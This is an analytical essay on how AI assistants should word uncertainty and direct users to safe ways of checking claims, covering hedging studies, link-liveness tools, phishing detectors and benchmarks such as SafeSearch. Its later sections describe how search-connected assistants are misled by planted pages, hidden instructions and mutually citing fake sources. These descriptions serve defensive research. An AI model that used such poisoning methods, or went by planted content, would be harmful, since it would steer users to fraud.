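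The card number beats the search by $49.50 in both rows. If the two checks are equally good at revealing a mistake, this gap doesn't depend on how likely a mistake is, so the assistant can choose which route to name without knowing that likelihood. It also doesn't need to know how many people will follow the advice. If only a third do, the savings and the costs both fall to a third, which doesn't change whether the advice is worthwhile.

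### Problems with the rule

Nobody knows p or q with much precision. With a 5% chance of a mistake, the open search breaks even when q is about 1.6%. Netcraft found malicious links in 1.7% of assistants' answers about logging in to large banks and retailers. That isn't an estimate of q, because many people who see a bad link won't click on it or fall for the page, but it is close enough to the threshold that the invented 1% isn't enough to decide whether to advise an open search.

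The chance of a mistake and the risk of searching also tend to rise together. An assistant is more likely to be wrong about an obscure lender than about a large bank, and a search about the lender is more likely to lead into a data void. Suppose the chance of a mistake rises to 20%, but the search now reveals it only 40% of the time and causes harm 5% of the time. On average, the search saves $160 and costs $252. The search is now a worse idea even though the assistant is more likely to be wrong, while the number on the card has become more valuable.

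A check is even less likely to reveal a mistake when it relies on the same source as the claim. If the search returns the same planted pages that misled the assistant, d might be 0.1, and the saving at a 5% chance of a mistake drops from $80 to $10. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between attempted and successful verification. The distinction matters here because the user runs the risk by attempting the check but benefits only if it succeeds.

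The rule also leaves out the chance that a check will lead someone to reject a true claim, as searching did for some people in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues. This adds a cost of (1 − p) × f × M, where f is the chance that checking a true claim leads the user to reject it and M is the resulting loss. If f is 5% and a customer who ignores a genuine bank message loses $200, the extra cost is $9.50, which cuts the net value of the open search from $28 to $18.50. For a news story, where believing something false may do the reader little harm, this term could easily outweigh the harm that checking prevents.

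The low threshold for safe routes creates a final problem. If the card number is worth mentioning whenever there is at least a 0.16% chance of a mistake, an assistant that follows the rule will mention it almost every time, and people may stop noticing a warning they see constantly. The rule doesn't account for this because it evaluates each piece of advice separately. Suppose a warning worth $13.50 raises the chance that the user ignores a later one, worth $77.50, by 20 percentage points. The expected loss is $15.50, which is more than the first warning is worth, so the assistant should have left that warning out.

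### Blanket disclaimers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the blanket disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

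The students took so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have made them take much less. The estimate of the warning's effect is also too imprecise to rule out that it halved or doubled the odds of a change. The trial measured whether students accepted advice, not whether they looked anything up.

A warning can also make people more cautious without improving their judgment. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gave 400 people logic puzzles and estimation tasks, then showed them a model's advice with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that left them to work out the answer. These measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice.

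There is weaker evidence that people read disclaimers as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people, one of whom said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence. The survey also asked how much the disclaimer had influenced people's opinion. Those who saw no disclaimer gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 from those who saw one in a banner at the top. Because the first group had no disclaimer to be influenced by, these ratings are of little use for judging whether anyone had stopped noticing the warnings.

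### Calibrated hedges

Calibrated hedges would solve much of this problem by giving users a rough idea of how likely a claim is to be wrong. If an assistant's "I'm fairly sure" claims were wrong 5% of the time and its "I'm guessing" claims 50% of the time, users could learn which ones to check.

Current hedges are much less informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested how language models express doubt and found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Only 2.1% were flatly assertive, and the rest fell into a middle category called "qualified". Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. But 36% of hedged answers were right, and 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong.

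These percentages imply that models hedged about 17% of their answers. A user who checked only those would catch at most a quarter of the mistakes, while checking the same number at random would catch about a sixth. The hedges help a little, but a user who trusts every unhedged answer will miss most mistakes.

Some questions leave out a detail needed to answer them. For example, the answer to "What is the fraud number?" depends on the bank and the country. When the models answered such questions, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of 471 answers stated the model's assumption or pointed out the missing detail. Saying "I'm assuming you mean the UK bank" would be more useful than expressing general doubt, because the user can see at once whether the assumption is right.

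A model's words don't reliably match its internal confidence, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews similar evidence. In one study it covers, models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A customer who thinks someone is emptying their account may therefore get less information about how uncertain the answer is than someone asking out of curiosity.

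Hedging only some claims could also make people more likely to believe the mistakes left unhedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI worker hedged when its own measure of uncertainty was high. It hedged 29 wrong statements and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged mistakes fell by about 16 percentage points, while acceptance of the unhedged mistakes rose from 56% to 62%. No difference between the conditions with and without this hedging was statistically significant, so the rise may be due to chance. But we would expect such a rise if people learn that the AI warns them when it is unsure.

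### How often models guess

A user also needs to know which model they are using. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how they handle factual questions they can't answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon a month earlier.

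The company calls this the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that knows a great deal but usually guesses when it doesn't know can therefore have a high rate and still give few wrong answers. The last column below shows wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers.

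| Model and effort setting | Questions answered correctly | Guessing rate | Wrong among right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57% | 13% |

The last column, Opus's 65%, and Fable's 57% are calculated from the published figures using the test's overall score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

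"I don't know" is the strongest hedge an assistant can give. Argon gives a reply like this, or only a partial answer, to about half of these questions, so a user can place considerable trust in the answers it does give. When Opus commits to an answer, it is wrong about one time in five, so its willingness to answer is less reassuring. The same small-print warning under both would be too strong for Argon and too weak for Opus. However, a refusal can also lead the user to run an open search, so it should also come with a safe way to find the answer.

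The questions are hard and test a model's recall, so the error rates don't apply to everyday questions or to an assistant that searches the web. The rates also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but two months later it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates also vary with the effort setting. Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

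Users also can't rely on a single published number. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% the same day. Both are far below Artificial Analysis' figure of 51% for the same model, presumably because the tests use different questions and count different things. A user who has learned how often an assistant is right when it says "probably" can't assume that rate will stay the same after an update.

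### Showing people where the doubt lies

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found in a test with 192 people that more detailed warnings about uncertainty can hinder readers instead of helping them. More detail might be expected to help because a hedge on a whole answer leaves the reader to find the doubtful part, which may be one number among ten sound sentences.

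Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of a model's prepared answers, half of which were wrong. They could open links in the answers or search Google. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. A second saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

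| | No display | Argument diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said they relied on the AI | 67.5% | 74.3% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 64.6% |

All but the last of these differences were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. When individual words were shaded, people didn't check significantly more or less, but they agreed with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% with no display). The single bar didn't significantly change checking or agreement, but it made people less confident in their own answers.

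The drop in checking may be less harmful than it looks. People who saw the diagram searched on 16% of the questions the AI had answered correctly and 34% of those it had got wrong. Without a display, people searched on about 34% of questions whether the AI was right or wrong, so most of the lost searches probably concerned correct answers. The figures for link clicks are less reliable. The paper reports click rates in the diagram group of 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which can't average to the overall rate of 32%.

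Better-aimed searches still didn't lead to better answers. People who saw the diagram accepted 52% of the wrong answers, the same as those without it, and rejected 18% of the right ones. The questions were hard, and one participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence got only half of them right, no better than chance. The scores came from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers deliberately left its overconfidence uncorrected, so more accurate scores might have helped.

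Telling people what kind of mistake to expect may work better than shading doubtful text red, which only shows them where to look. Blanchard and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people got better at spotting a system's errors after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. *U-Lens* (2026), which studies uncertainty in long answers, treats finding the doubtful part as only the first step, before people evaluate it and decide what to do. If an assistant says "I often get small lenders' phone numbers wrong", the user knows which part of the answer to check and why.

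### Four examples of better wording

In the examples below, the better version names the doubtful part, the route and something to avoid.

| Case | Weak wording | Better wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank message | "This looks genuine, but verify with your bank." | "I can't tell from the text whether your bank sent this. Call the number printed on your card. Don't use the link or number in the message, or a number from a search." |
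| Medical dose | "Always consult a healthcare professional." | "I'm not sure this maximum dose applies to a child. Check the leaflet in the box or ask a pharmacist before giving any. Don't go by a number in a search summary." |
| News claim | "Search for 'engineered famine' to confirm this." | "I can't find who first reported this. Search for 'US food shortage' and look for a report from a news outlet you already know. Don't paste in the headline." |
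| Software download | "Make sure you download it from a trusted source." | "I know the program's name, but I'm not sure of its web address. Look for it in your computer's own app store and check the developer's name. Close any page that tells you to paste in a command." |

In each weak version, the user has to work out what the assistant was unsure of or how to check it safely. "Verify with your bank" is the most dangerous, because a worried customer could reasonably follow it by calling the number in the message.

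The news example supplies the search terms because the one-sentence tips that Elsweiler and colleagues tried didn't help. In the study by Aslett and colleagues, leaving the word "engineered" out of the search kept unreliable sites out of the results. Neither study tested search terms written by an assistant, so the benefit of supplying them is an inference, and an assistant could also choose misleading terms.

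All four of the better versions use "I" when expressing doubt, and some evidence suggests this helps. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Nobody appears to have tested these four pairs on users. The better versions are harder for a model to write because it has to identify which part of its answer is doubtful, and models often fail to. The route for checking is easier to get right. Even if the assistant wrongly says it is certain the message is genuine, a customer who follows its advice to call the number on the card can find out the truth.

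### Whether warnings put people off checking

Each of the better versions adds a warning about how a check can go wrong. After reading the warning, some people may decide that checking is too dangerous or too much trouble, and just believe the assistant.

Whether that would outweigh the benefit depends on what people would have done without the warning. Suppose, using the invented bank figures again, that everyone would have run an open search, and that the warning persuades some of them to call the number on the card while the others give up checking. If the claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an open search is worth $28 and calling the card number is worth $77.50, so the warning does more good than harm as long as fewer than 64% give up. If the chance is 50%, those values are $748 and $797.50, so the warning does more harm than good if more than about 6% give up. If people would have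 called the number on the card anyway, the warning does harm if it puts off even one of them.

The objection is therefore strongest when the assistant is probably wrong, which is also when it is most likely to warn people. In that case, it would do better to say plainly that it is unsure than to dwell on the dangers of searching.

There is little direct evidence of how many people would give up checking. The diagram in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues reduced checking, but participants who explained why they hadn't checked said they trusted the AI or found its answer complete, not that they feared what they might find. A study by Spearing and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, found that discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. Warnings about web searches could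 fail in the same way, leaving people wary of searching but no better at recognising a fake page.

A warning is less likely to put people off if it follows a step they can take immediately. For example, an assistant can say "Call the number on your card" before "Be careful, search results may contain scams", since the warning alone doesn't tell the customer what to do.

Sometimes the assistant knows of no safe way to check a claim, for example when a company has no support line. It can then suggest waiting. Waiting a day to act on an unexpected text message usually does little harm, since the user can still contact a genuine bank tomorrow. But delay could seriously harm a sick child whose parent is unsure of a dose, so the assistant should send the parent to a pharmacist or an emergency service straight away.

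## Safer ways to check

In the bank example, calling the number on the card was safer than searching for the number because a fraudster has little chance of changing what the card says. The other ways of checking can also be roughly ranked by who could have tampered with them. An assistant can also do some of the checking itself before it sends the user anywhere.

### Seven routes in order of independence

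| Route | What it protects against | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A phone number on a bank card or contract | Planted numbers, fake websites, made-up addresses | The fraudster wrote the contract |
| A web address the user remembers or has bookmarked | Fake sites in messages and search results | The user misremembers or mistypes it |
| An official register | Companies that don't exist or have no licence | The fraudster borrows a real company's name |
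| Someone the user knows | Strangers posing as that person | A criminal controls that person's account |
| A named institution, without a link | Addresses the assistant made up | The user searches for it and finds a fake |
| A page the assistant cites | Mistakes in the assistant's summary | The fraudster wrote the page |
| An open search | Errors that reliable pages have already corrected | Fraudsters' pages appear in the results |

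This order is based on a judgement about who controls each route, and nobody appears to have compared all seven in an experiment. The route also has to be able to answer the question. Calling a bank's fraud line won't help a user check a news story, and a pharmacist knows more about a child's dose than a brother does, even if the brother is harder to impersonate. The assistant should suggest the most independent route that can answer the question.

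### Numbers and addresses the user already has

Calling the phone number on a contract is as safe as calling the one on a bank card only if the company behind the contract is genuine. Someone who doubts an investment scheme and calls the number in its paperwork will reach the people running the scheme.

The customer also has to make the call themselves. An incoming call that displays the bank's number is weak evidence that the bank is calling, because callers can fake the number. Ofcom's *Combating Scam calls* (2025) describes a proposal to address one form of this faking, in which calls from abroad appear to come from UK mobile numbers. The first UK phone company to receive such a call would have to mark the number as withheld.

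Singapore is trying to make the displayed number more useful. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Know Who's Calling* (2026), outgoing police calls have shown a single number, 6000 0999, since November 2. A call from "the police" that shows another number is now suspicious, but the right number isn't proof if a criminal can fake it. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes a stronger method, in which the country's major banks show a notification in their apps when they call a customer. A scammer who fakes the bank's number can't produce that notification, because it comes through an app the customer already has.

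An installed app or a bookmark works much like a printed number. The police brief advises people who get an unexpected message about a parcel to avoid its links and check on the courier's official website or app. Typing an address from memory is slightly less safe. Someone who remembers only the bank's name and guesses the ending is making up an address, as a language model can, and if the guess is wrong, a criminal may own that address.

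### Short official numbers

In the UK, people can call 159 to reach their bank. MoneyWeek's *159* explains that callers usually pick their bank from a menu and reach its fraud team, which tells them whether a call or message was genuine. Stop Scams UK's *Six new brands join 159* reports over a million calls since September 2021, and more than 1,300 a day. These figures don't measure how much fraud the service prevents.

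A number like this is a good one for an assistant to give out. It is short, widely published and the same for every member bank, so the assistant is unlikely to get it wrong. The user may not need to ask the assistant for it next time.

Calling 159 doesn't work for everyone. Stop Scams UK says the 27 member brands cover over 99.2% of UK current accounts, but Nationwide is the only building society on its list. The customer of the small building society in the earlier example would probably find no menu option for it. The coverage figure doesn't reflect such gaps because many small societies offer savings and mortgages but no current accounts. MoneyWeek adds that phone companies charge for the call, and that the banks set up 159 for banking scams, not pension or investment fraud.

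*Stop*, Brill Parish Council's notice about 159, tells people to call the number whenever someone contacts them claiming to be from their bank, "even if they are not suspicious". This is good advice because a skilled fraudster gives the victim no reason to be suspicious. The notice also says that 159 never calls anyone, so an incoming call from "159" is a scam.

Singapore's equivalent, the 1799 ScamShield Helpline, takes questions about any kind of scam. It handled over 128,000 calls and online chats in its first year, according to the National Crime Prevention Council's *1st Anniversary of the 1799 ScamShield Helpline* (2025), and about 80% of callers wanted to know whether something was a scam. The council also promotes an app that checks suspicious calls, websites and messages. The helpline takes a wider range of questions than 159, but its staff have only the caller's description to go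 on, while a bank can look up whether it sent the message.

That description can be enough. Mothership (2025) reports that a supposed financial official told a man to withdraw S$40,000 (Singapore dollars) and hand it to an "undercover officer". The man withdrew the money, but called 1799 while the supposed officer waited downstairs. The agent pointed out the signs of a scam and told him to file a police report, and he lost nothing.

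One case can't show how often the helpline succeeds. Scam cases in Singapore fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and losses fell by 17.9%, but the police and banks made many changes in that time. The police alone disrupted 52,200 malicious websites in those six months.

The right number also depends on the country, so the assistant should say which one it is assuming.

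### Registers and people the user knows

A financial regulator's register can show whether a company exists and has permission to do business, but not whether the person who sent a message works there. A scammer who uses a real company's name and registration number will pass a quick lookup. The lookup is much more useful if the register lists contact details and the user calls the company using those instead of the ones in the message. The user still has to find the real register, so the assistant should give the regulator's exact name.

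Asking a friend or relative whether they sent a message fails if the question goes to an account that a criminal controls. The Singapore police recorded 391 cases in the first half of 2026 in which scammers took over someone's WhatsApp account and wrote to that person's contacts, often asking for an emergency loan or help with a bank transfer. Victims typically found out after they had paid, when they checked with the real owner. The same check would have worked before they paid if they had made it outside the hijacked account. "Ask your friend whether they sent this" is therefore incomplete advice, and it is safer to tell the user to call the friend instead of replying in the chat.

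### Institutions, cited pages and searches

If an assistant names an institution without giving a link, it can't give a made-up address, but the user has to find a way to contact the institution, and the suspicious message may offer one. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating DBS And Shopee Via iMessage* (2026) describes scammers who posed as fraud investigators from the bank DBS or support staff from the shopping site Shopee, wrote that a pending transaction needed urgent verification, and gave a hotline to call. A recipient told only to "check with DBS" might well have called that hotline. The assistant should also say how to reach the bank, for example through the app the customer already uses.

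A page the assistant cites is only a slightly better place to look than an open search. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, the revised version of their study, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared 2,875 web addresses from AI search products and ordinary search engines. They found the AI products' results safer and more useful.

However, a cited page is often where the assistant got the claim, so if the page is false, the user will find the same error there. An open search offers other pages, so someone practised at comparing sources may do better with a search, although most people in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues did not.

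### Testing whether links work

All these methods leave the checking to the user. An assistant can do some of it, starting by testing whether its own links work.

In their April 2026 study, Rao and colleagues tested the links in answers by ten models and research agents. They report 53,090 links in total, but the counts for the ten models add up to 23,269, so the larger figure may include models they left out of the analysis. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of links didn't work, depending on the model. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had a higher share of broken links than ordinary search-connected models (16.2% against 6.8%).

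A second set contained 168,021 links from three models answering experts' questions in 32 fields, and 8.2% of the links didn't work. The failure rate varied widely by field. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where a reader may badly need to check. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The researchers also released a tool called urlhealth, which a model can run on its own links. It requests each address and labels the link live if a page loads. If the site reports that the page is missing, the tool looks for a copy in a web archive to tell dead pages from made-up ones, as Amani and colleagues did. It labels all other links "unknown", including those to sites that block automated visitors.

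Three models used the tool while answering 435 questions, replacing links that failed.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with it | Links labelled "unknown" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The share of broken links fell to under 1% for every model, a 6- to 79-fold reduction. But those rates count only links the tool could confirm as broken. If 11% of the unknown links were dead, as in the team's browser test, the true share was about 1% to 3%, still a large improvement.

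The model also has to act on the tool's results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. It finished with 7.5% of its links broken.

### Why a working link can be dangerous

Like any liveness check, urlhealth passes a working phishing site, and it is weakest against phantom domains. While a made-up domain is unregistered, no site responds, so urlhealth labels the link "unknown" instead of "likely hallucinated". Once an attacker registers the domain and puts up a page, the label changes to "live", and the tool never warns that the link is dangerous.

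A liveness check can even make things worse. Suppose a model doesn't know the building society's fraud page and would make up one of three domains, each equally likely, and a phisher has registered one of them. Without a check, a third of users get the phishing link and the rest get an error. If the assistant keeps trying until a link loads, every user gets the phishing link. A developer who measures only dead links would count that change as a success. This example is invented, and a model with a search tool may well find the real page on its second attempt.

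Rao and colleagues suggest letting models cite only pages they have visited. This would stop them from making up addresses, but they could still cite a fraudster's page that turned up in a search.

### Screening links for fraud

Luo and colleagues built a defence that looks for fraud directly. A second AI system reviews the text of the finished answer for signs of phishing, malware and scams. It then runs every link through a detector and adds warnings and safer alternatives to the answer. In the main version, the detector is a language model that checks the address and the page's content for signs such as a well-known brand's login form on a free hosting service.

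The defence dealt with 36 of 46 risky answers (78%). The detector caught 67 of 83 malicious links and wrongly flagged 13 of 121 harmless ones (10.7%). A stricter detector caught all the malicious links but also flagged 83 of the harmless ones. A third detector raised few false alarms but caught only 2 of the malicious links.

The separate detector seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the experiment, a model that only reviewed the text left 64 of 70 risky answers still risky. Adding a link detector cut that to 12, although this detector, too, flagged many harmless links.

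A false-alarm rate of 10.7% might be tolerable if fraudulent links were common. In the test, 41% of the links were malicious, so 67 of the detector's 80 warnings (84%) were right. Real answers contain far fewer malicious links, only 0.28% in Netcraft's 2026 test, or 28 in every 10,000. At that rate, the two detectors would perform as follows.

| Detector | Malicious links caught | Harmless links flagged | Warnings that are right |
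| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 23 of 28 | 1,071 of 9,972 | 2% |
| Stricter | 28 of 28 | 6,840 of 9,972 | 0.4% |

About 49 of every 50 warnings from the main detector would be wrong, and users would soon learn to ignore them. Some would leave their bank's real page to run an open search, which is worse than ignoring the warning. For half the warnings to be right, the detector could flag only about 0.23% of harmless links. In the test, it flagged nearly 50 times that share.

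The calculation may be too pessimistic, because the harmless links in the test seem to have come from searches that also returned malicious sites. Everyday links are probably easier to recognise as harmless. But even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about four false warnings for every correct one.

### What the products do now

The protections described so far depend largely on users and developers. OpenAI's users have to review linked sites themselves, Anthropic's limit on domains helps only if a developer draws up a list, and the Chrome and macOS warnings appear after the user has followed a harmful page's instructions.

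Some evidence suggests that the companies have improved their search results. In the slides for their conference talk, Luo and colleagues say the AI products became safer than ordinary search engines after they emailed the companies. They don't say what the companies changed. Their attack using documentation for an invented trading platform still worked on OpenAI's o3-mini with search.

Letting the model judge links unaided is risky. In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues assembled 61,845 test cases with disguised malicious addresses and found serious weaknesses in how models handle them. An assistant that opens a link to check it for the user may be fooled by the same kinds of disguise. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that filtering out unreliable search results and reminding the model to be careful both reduce the risk, but neither removes it.

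### The cost of favouring well-known sites

Developers can cut false alarms sharply by exempting well-known sites. Luo and colleagues instruct their detector not to flag major search engines, popular forums, Wikipedia or official brand pages without direct evidence of harm.

Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 links lead to exempt sites and that all 28 malicious ones are among the other 1,000. The main detector would then raise about 104 false alarms instead of 1,071, and 18% of its warnings would be right instead of 2%. But the false alarms would all be about lesser-known sites, and about one in nine of the harmless ones would carry a fraud warning.

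The true rate for small sites could be higher, because many signs of phishing are also signs of being small or new. One detector Luo and colleagues describe penalises a site for a recently registered domain, a hyphen in the name or an address of 54 characters or more. A new charity with a long name could have all three. The main detector is also instructed to treat a software download as malicious unless it comes from the official vendor, a major app store or a reputable archive, so a lone programmer depends on the model recognising them as the vendor.

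Correct links matter most for customers of small firms, because risky links were more common for small brands in Podqi's test. A filter that hides unfamiliar sites protects these customers from fakes but may also hide the real shop.

In an example from Luo and colleagues, a user asked where to download the Chinese version of LINE, a messaging app, and the answer linked to a malicious site. The detector flagged every link in the answer. The second AI system suspected a malfunction, but it advised caution and sent the user to Google's and Apple's app stores. That was good advice, and flagging every link did little harm, because LINE is in both stores. If the user had asked about a small lender with no app, the system would have had nothing safe to offer.

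Languages with few large websites would probably lose more than English, since fewer of their sites would appear on any list of well-known ones. New publications would also lose, and so might their readers, because the first page to expose a new scam may be on a month-old site. If assistants don't show that page, the data void around the scam lasts longer. These are inferences from how the filters work, and none of the tests above measured how much small firms, minority languages or new publications lose.

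Developers could reduce this drawback by considering what users do on a page, as well as how well known it is. A strict filter makes sense for pages where users enter a password, make a payment or download a file, while an unfamiliar news site that people only read can do less harm. The assistant could also show a doubtful link with a specific warning, such as "This domain is three weeks old, and I can't confirm who owns it", so that the user can judge whether the doubt matters.

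### Three things a check should never require

An assistant often can't tell whether a page is genuine, but it can warn users about what a fake page is likely to ask for. No check should require the user to run a command, sign in through a link that somebody supplied, or approve a payment.

ClickFix pages break the first part of this rule, and the false alert in ChatGPT's summary could be used to break the second. The Singapore police describe a parcel scam that breaks the second and third parts. The victim receives a message that a courier couldn't deliver a parcel because of an invalid address. The link opens a copy of the courier's website, where the scammers request card or banking details and a small redelivery fee. The victim approves the transaction with their bank's security token and later finds payments they didn't intend to make. In some cases, scammers also used one-time passcodes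 from the victim to add the card to Apple Pay or Google Pay.

The rule about payments matters most, because scammers usually don't need to break into an account. Victims transferred the money themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026. Giving a cryptocurrency program permission to move tokens should count as a payment too, as the fake Sceptre case shows.

The rule excludes some legitimate checks. Technicians run commands to find faults, customers sign in to see whether a transaction is real, and some public registers charge for documents. Most of these have a safer version. The customer can sign in through the bank's own app, and someone who needs a document can pay for it after finding the register independently. For a computer fault, the assistant can often point to a settings page that shows the same information. If the check requires a command, the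 assistant should explain what the command does, and should never copy one from a web page it has just found.

The assistant can add one sentence to its advice: "If you are asked to pay, sign in or paste a command while checking, stop and call the number on your card." Users can follow this rule without knowing whether a page is fake.

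## How the behaviour can be tested

A developer who changes an assistant's wording or screens its links needs to test whether the change protects users. Counting bad links can't show this on its own, because an assistant that never suggests checking a claim would get a perfect score and still leave people to act on its mistakes. A full test would measure five things.

| What to measure | What failure looks like in the bank case |
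| --- | --- |
| Harmful route | The answer gives a fraudster's number, or suggests a search that turns one up |
| Warning | The answer shows a doubtful number without comment |
| Safer route | The answer doesn't mention the number on the card |
| Missing check | The answer calls a fake message genuine and suggests no check |
| Outcome | The customer calls the fraudster and hands over a passcode |

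A tester can judge everything except the outcome by reading the assistant's answer and trying the route it suggests, but judging the outcome requires watching what people do. Existing tests cover only parts of this. Landymore reports that Podqi's shopping test distinguished between risky sites that an assistant recommended, showed without comment or warned against, but the test examined only the answers.

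### How SafeSearch works

*SafeSearch*, first released in 2025, tests what search-connected assistants do when one of their search results is bad. It has 300 questions, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful instructions, prompt injection and misinformation.

The misinformation questions are the closest to what a user might ask when following advice to verify a claim. One is whether credible reports link a newly approved COVID-19 booster from "PharmaX" to hearing loss, which someone might ask after hearing a rumour. PharmaX appears to be invented, so the question falls into an extreme data void.

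A language model, o4-mini, wrote each case in three steps. It described a realistic situation in which a harmless question could lead to a bad outcome, then chose that outcome and the kind of website that would cause it. Finally, it wrote instructions for creating the website and a checklist for judging the answer. The researchers kept a case only if the bad page misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, that answered safely without it. They needed 2,590 drafts to get 300 cases.

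In each test, the researchers run a real Google search and add the bad page after its five results. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes the page to match the date of the test. If the assistant searches several times, the bad page appears only in the first set of results, so the assistant has a chance to find better evidence. GPT-4.1-mini then marks the answer against the checklist. On a sample of 200 answers, it agreed with one human reviewer 96% of the time and with another 98%.

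The researchers tested 17 models in up to three setups. In the simplest, the system searches for the user's exact question. In another, the model chooses up to three searches itself. The "deep research" setup splits the question into several searches and reviews the findings before answering. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for some of the models.

| Model | Exact question | Model chooses searches | Deep research |
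| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 58.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | Not tested |

Without the bad page, only 0.81% of answers were unsafe, so the page caused nearly all the failures. More searching usually helped, probably because the assistant could compare sources. However, GPT-5-mini did worse with deep research than when it chose its own searches. Misinformation was the hardest risk to resist. When models chose their own searches, it led to unsafe answers 67% of the time on average, compared with 51% to 53% for the other risks.

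These rates apply only once a bad page is in the results, so they don't measure how often users get unsafe answers overall. They also depend on how the cases were selected. Every case had already misled Qwen3-8B, which pushes the rates up, but a set chosen to mislead a stronger model would be harder still. The researchers tried this with advertising, and GPT-5-mini failed 31% of the time on 27 cases that had misled it at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 6% on 108 that hadn't.

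*SafeSearch* leaves out commercial products such as ChatGPT because the researchers had to control the search tool. It also grades only the content of the answer, so an assistant that replied "search for the fraud number" would normally pass, whatever the search returned.

### Newer models and conflicting rankings

Two tests from June 2026 cover newer models. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected ten real search results for each of 225 products. On the top three pages, they replaced the name of the most prominent real brand with an invented one and changed nothing else. The 12 models they tested recommended the invented brand between 13% and 74% of the time. When they altered only the first result, the two most easily misled models still recommended the invented brand 27% of the time. Failures were most common for restaurants (82%) and least common for phones and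 computers (23%), where models already have information about the real brands.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) put fabricated pages into the search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with clean results and once under each of six attacks. Instructions hidden in a page's code almost never worked. A single page that looked official succeeded 14% of the time, three apparently independent pages that agreed 25%, and three pages that cited one another 37%.

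With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 77% with three agreeing sources, while repeating the same source made little difference. This is a problem for the common advice to compare several sources, because an attacker can supply all of them.

The two tests rank the same models very differently.

| Model | Failures in Luo and Chen's test | Failures in Chen and colleagues' test |
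| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 9% |

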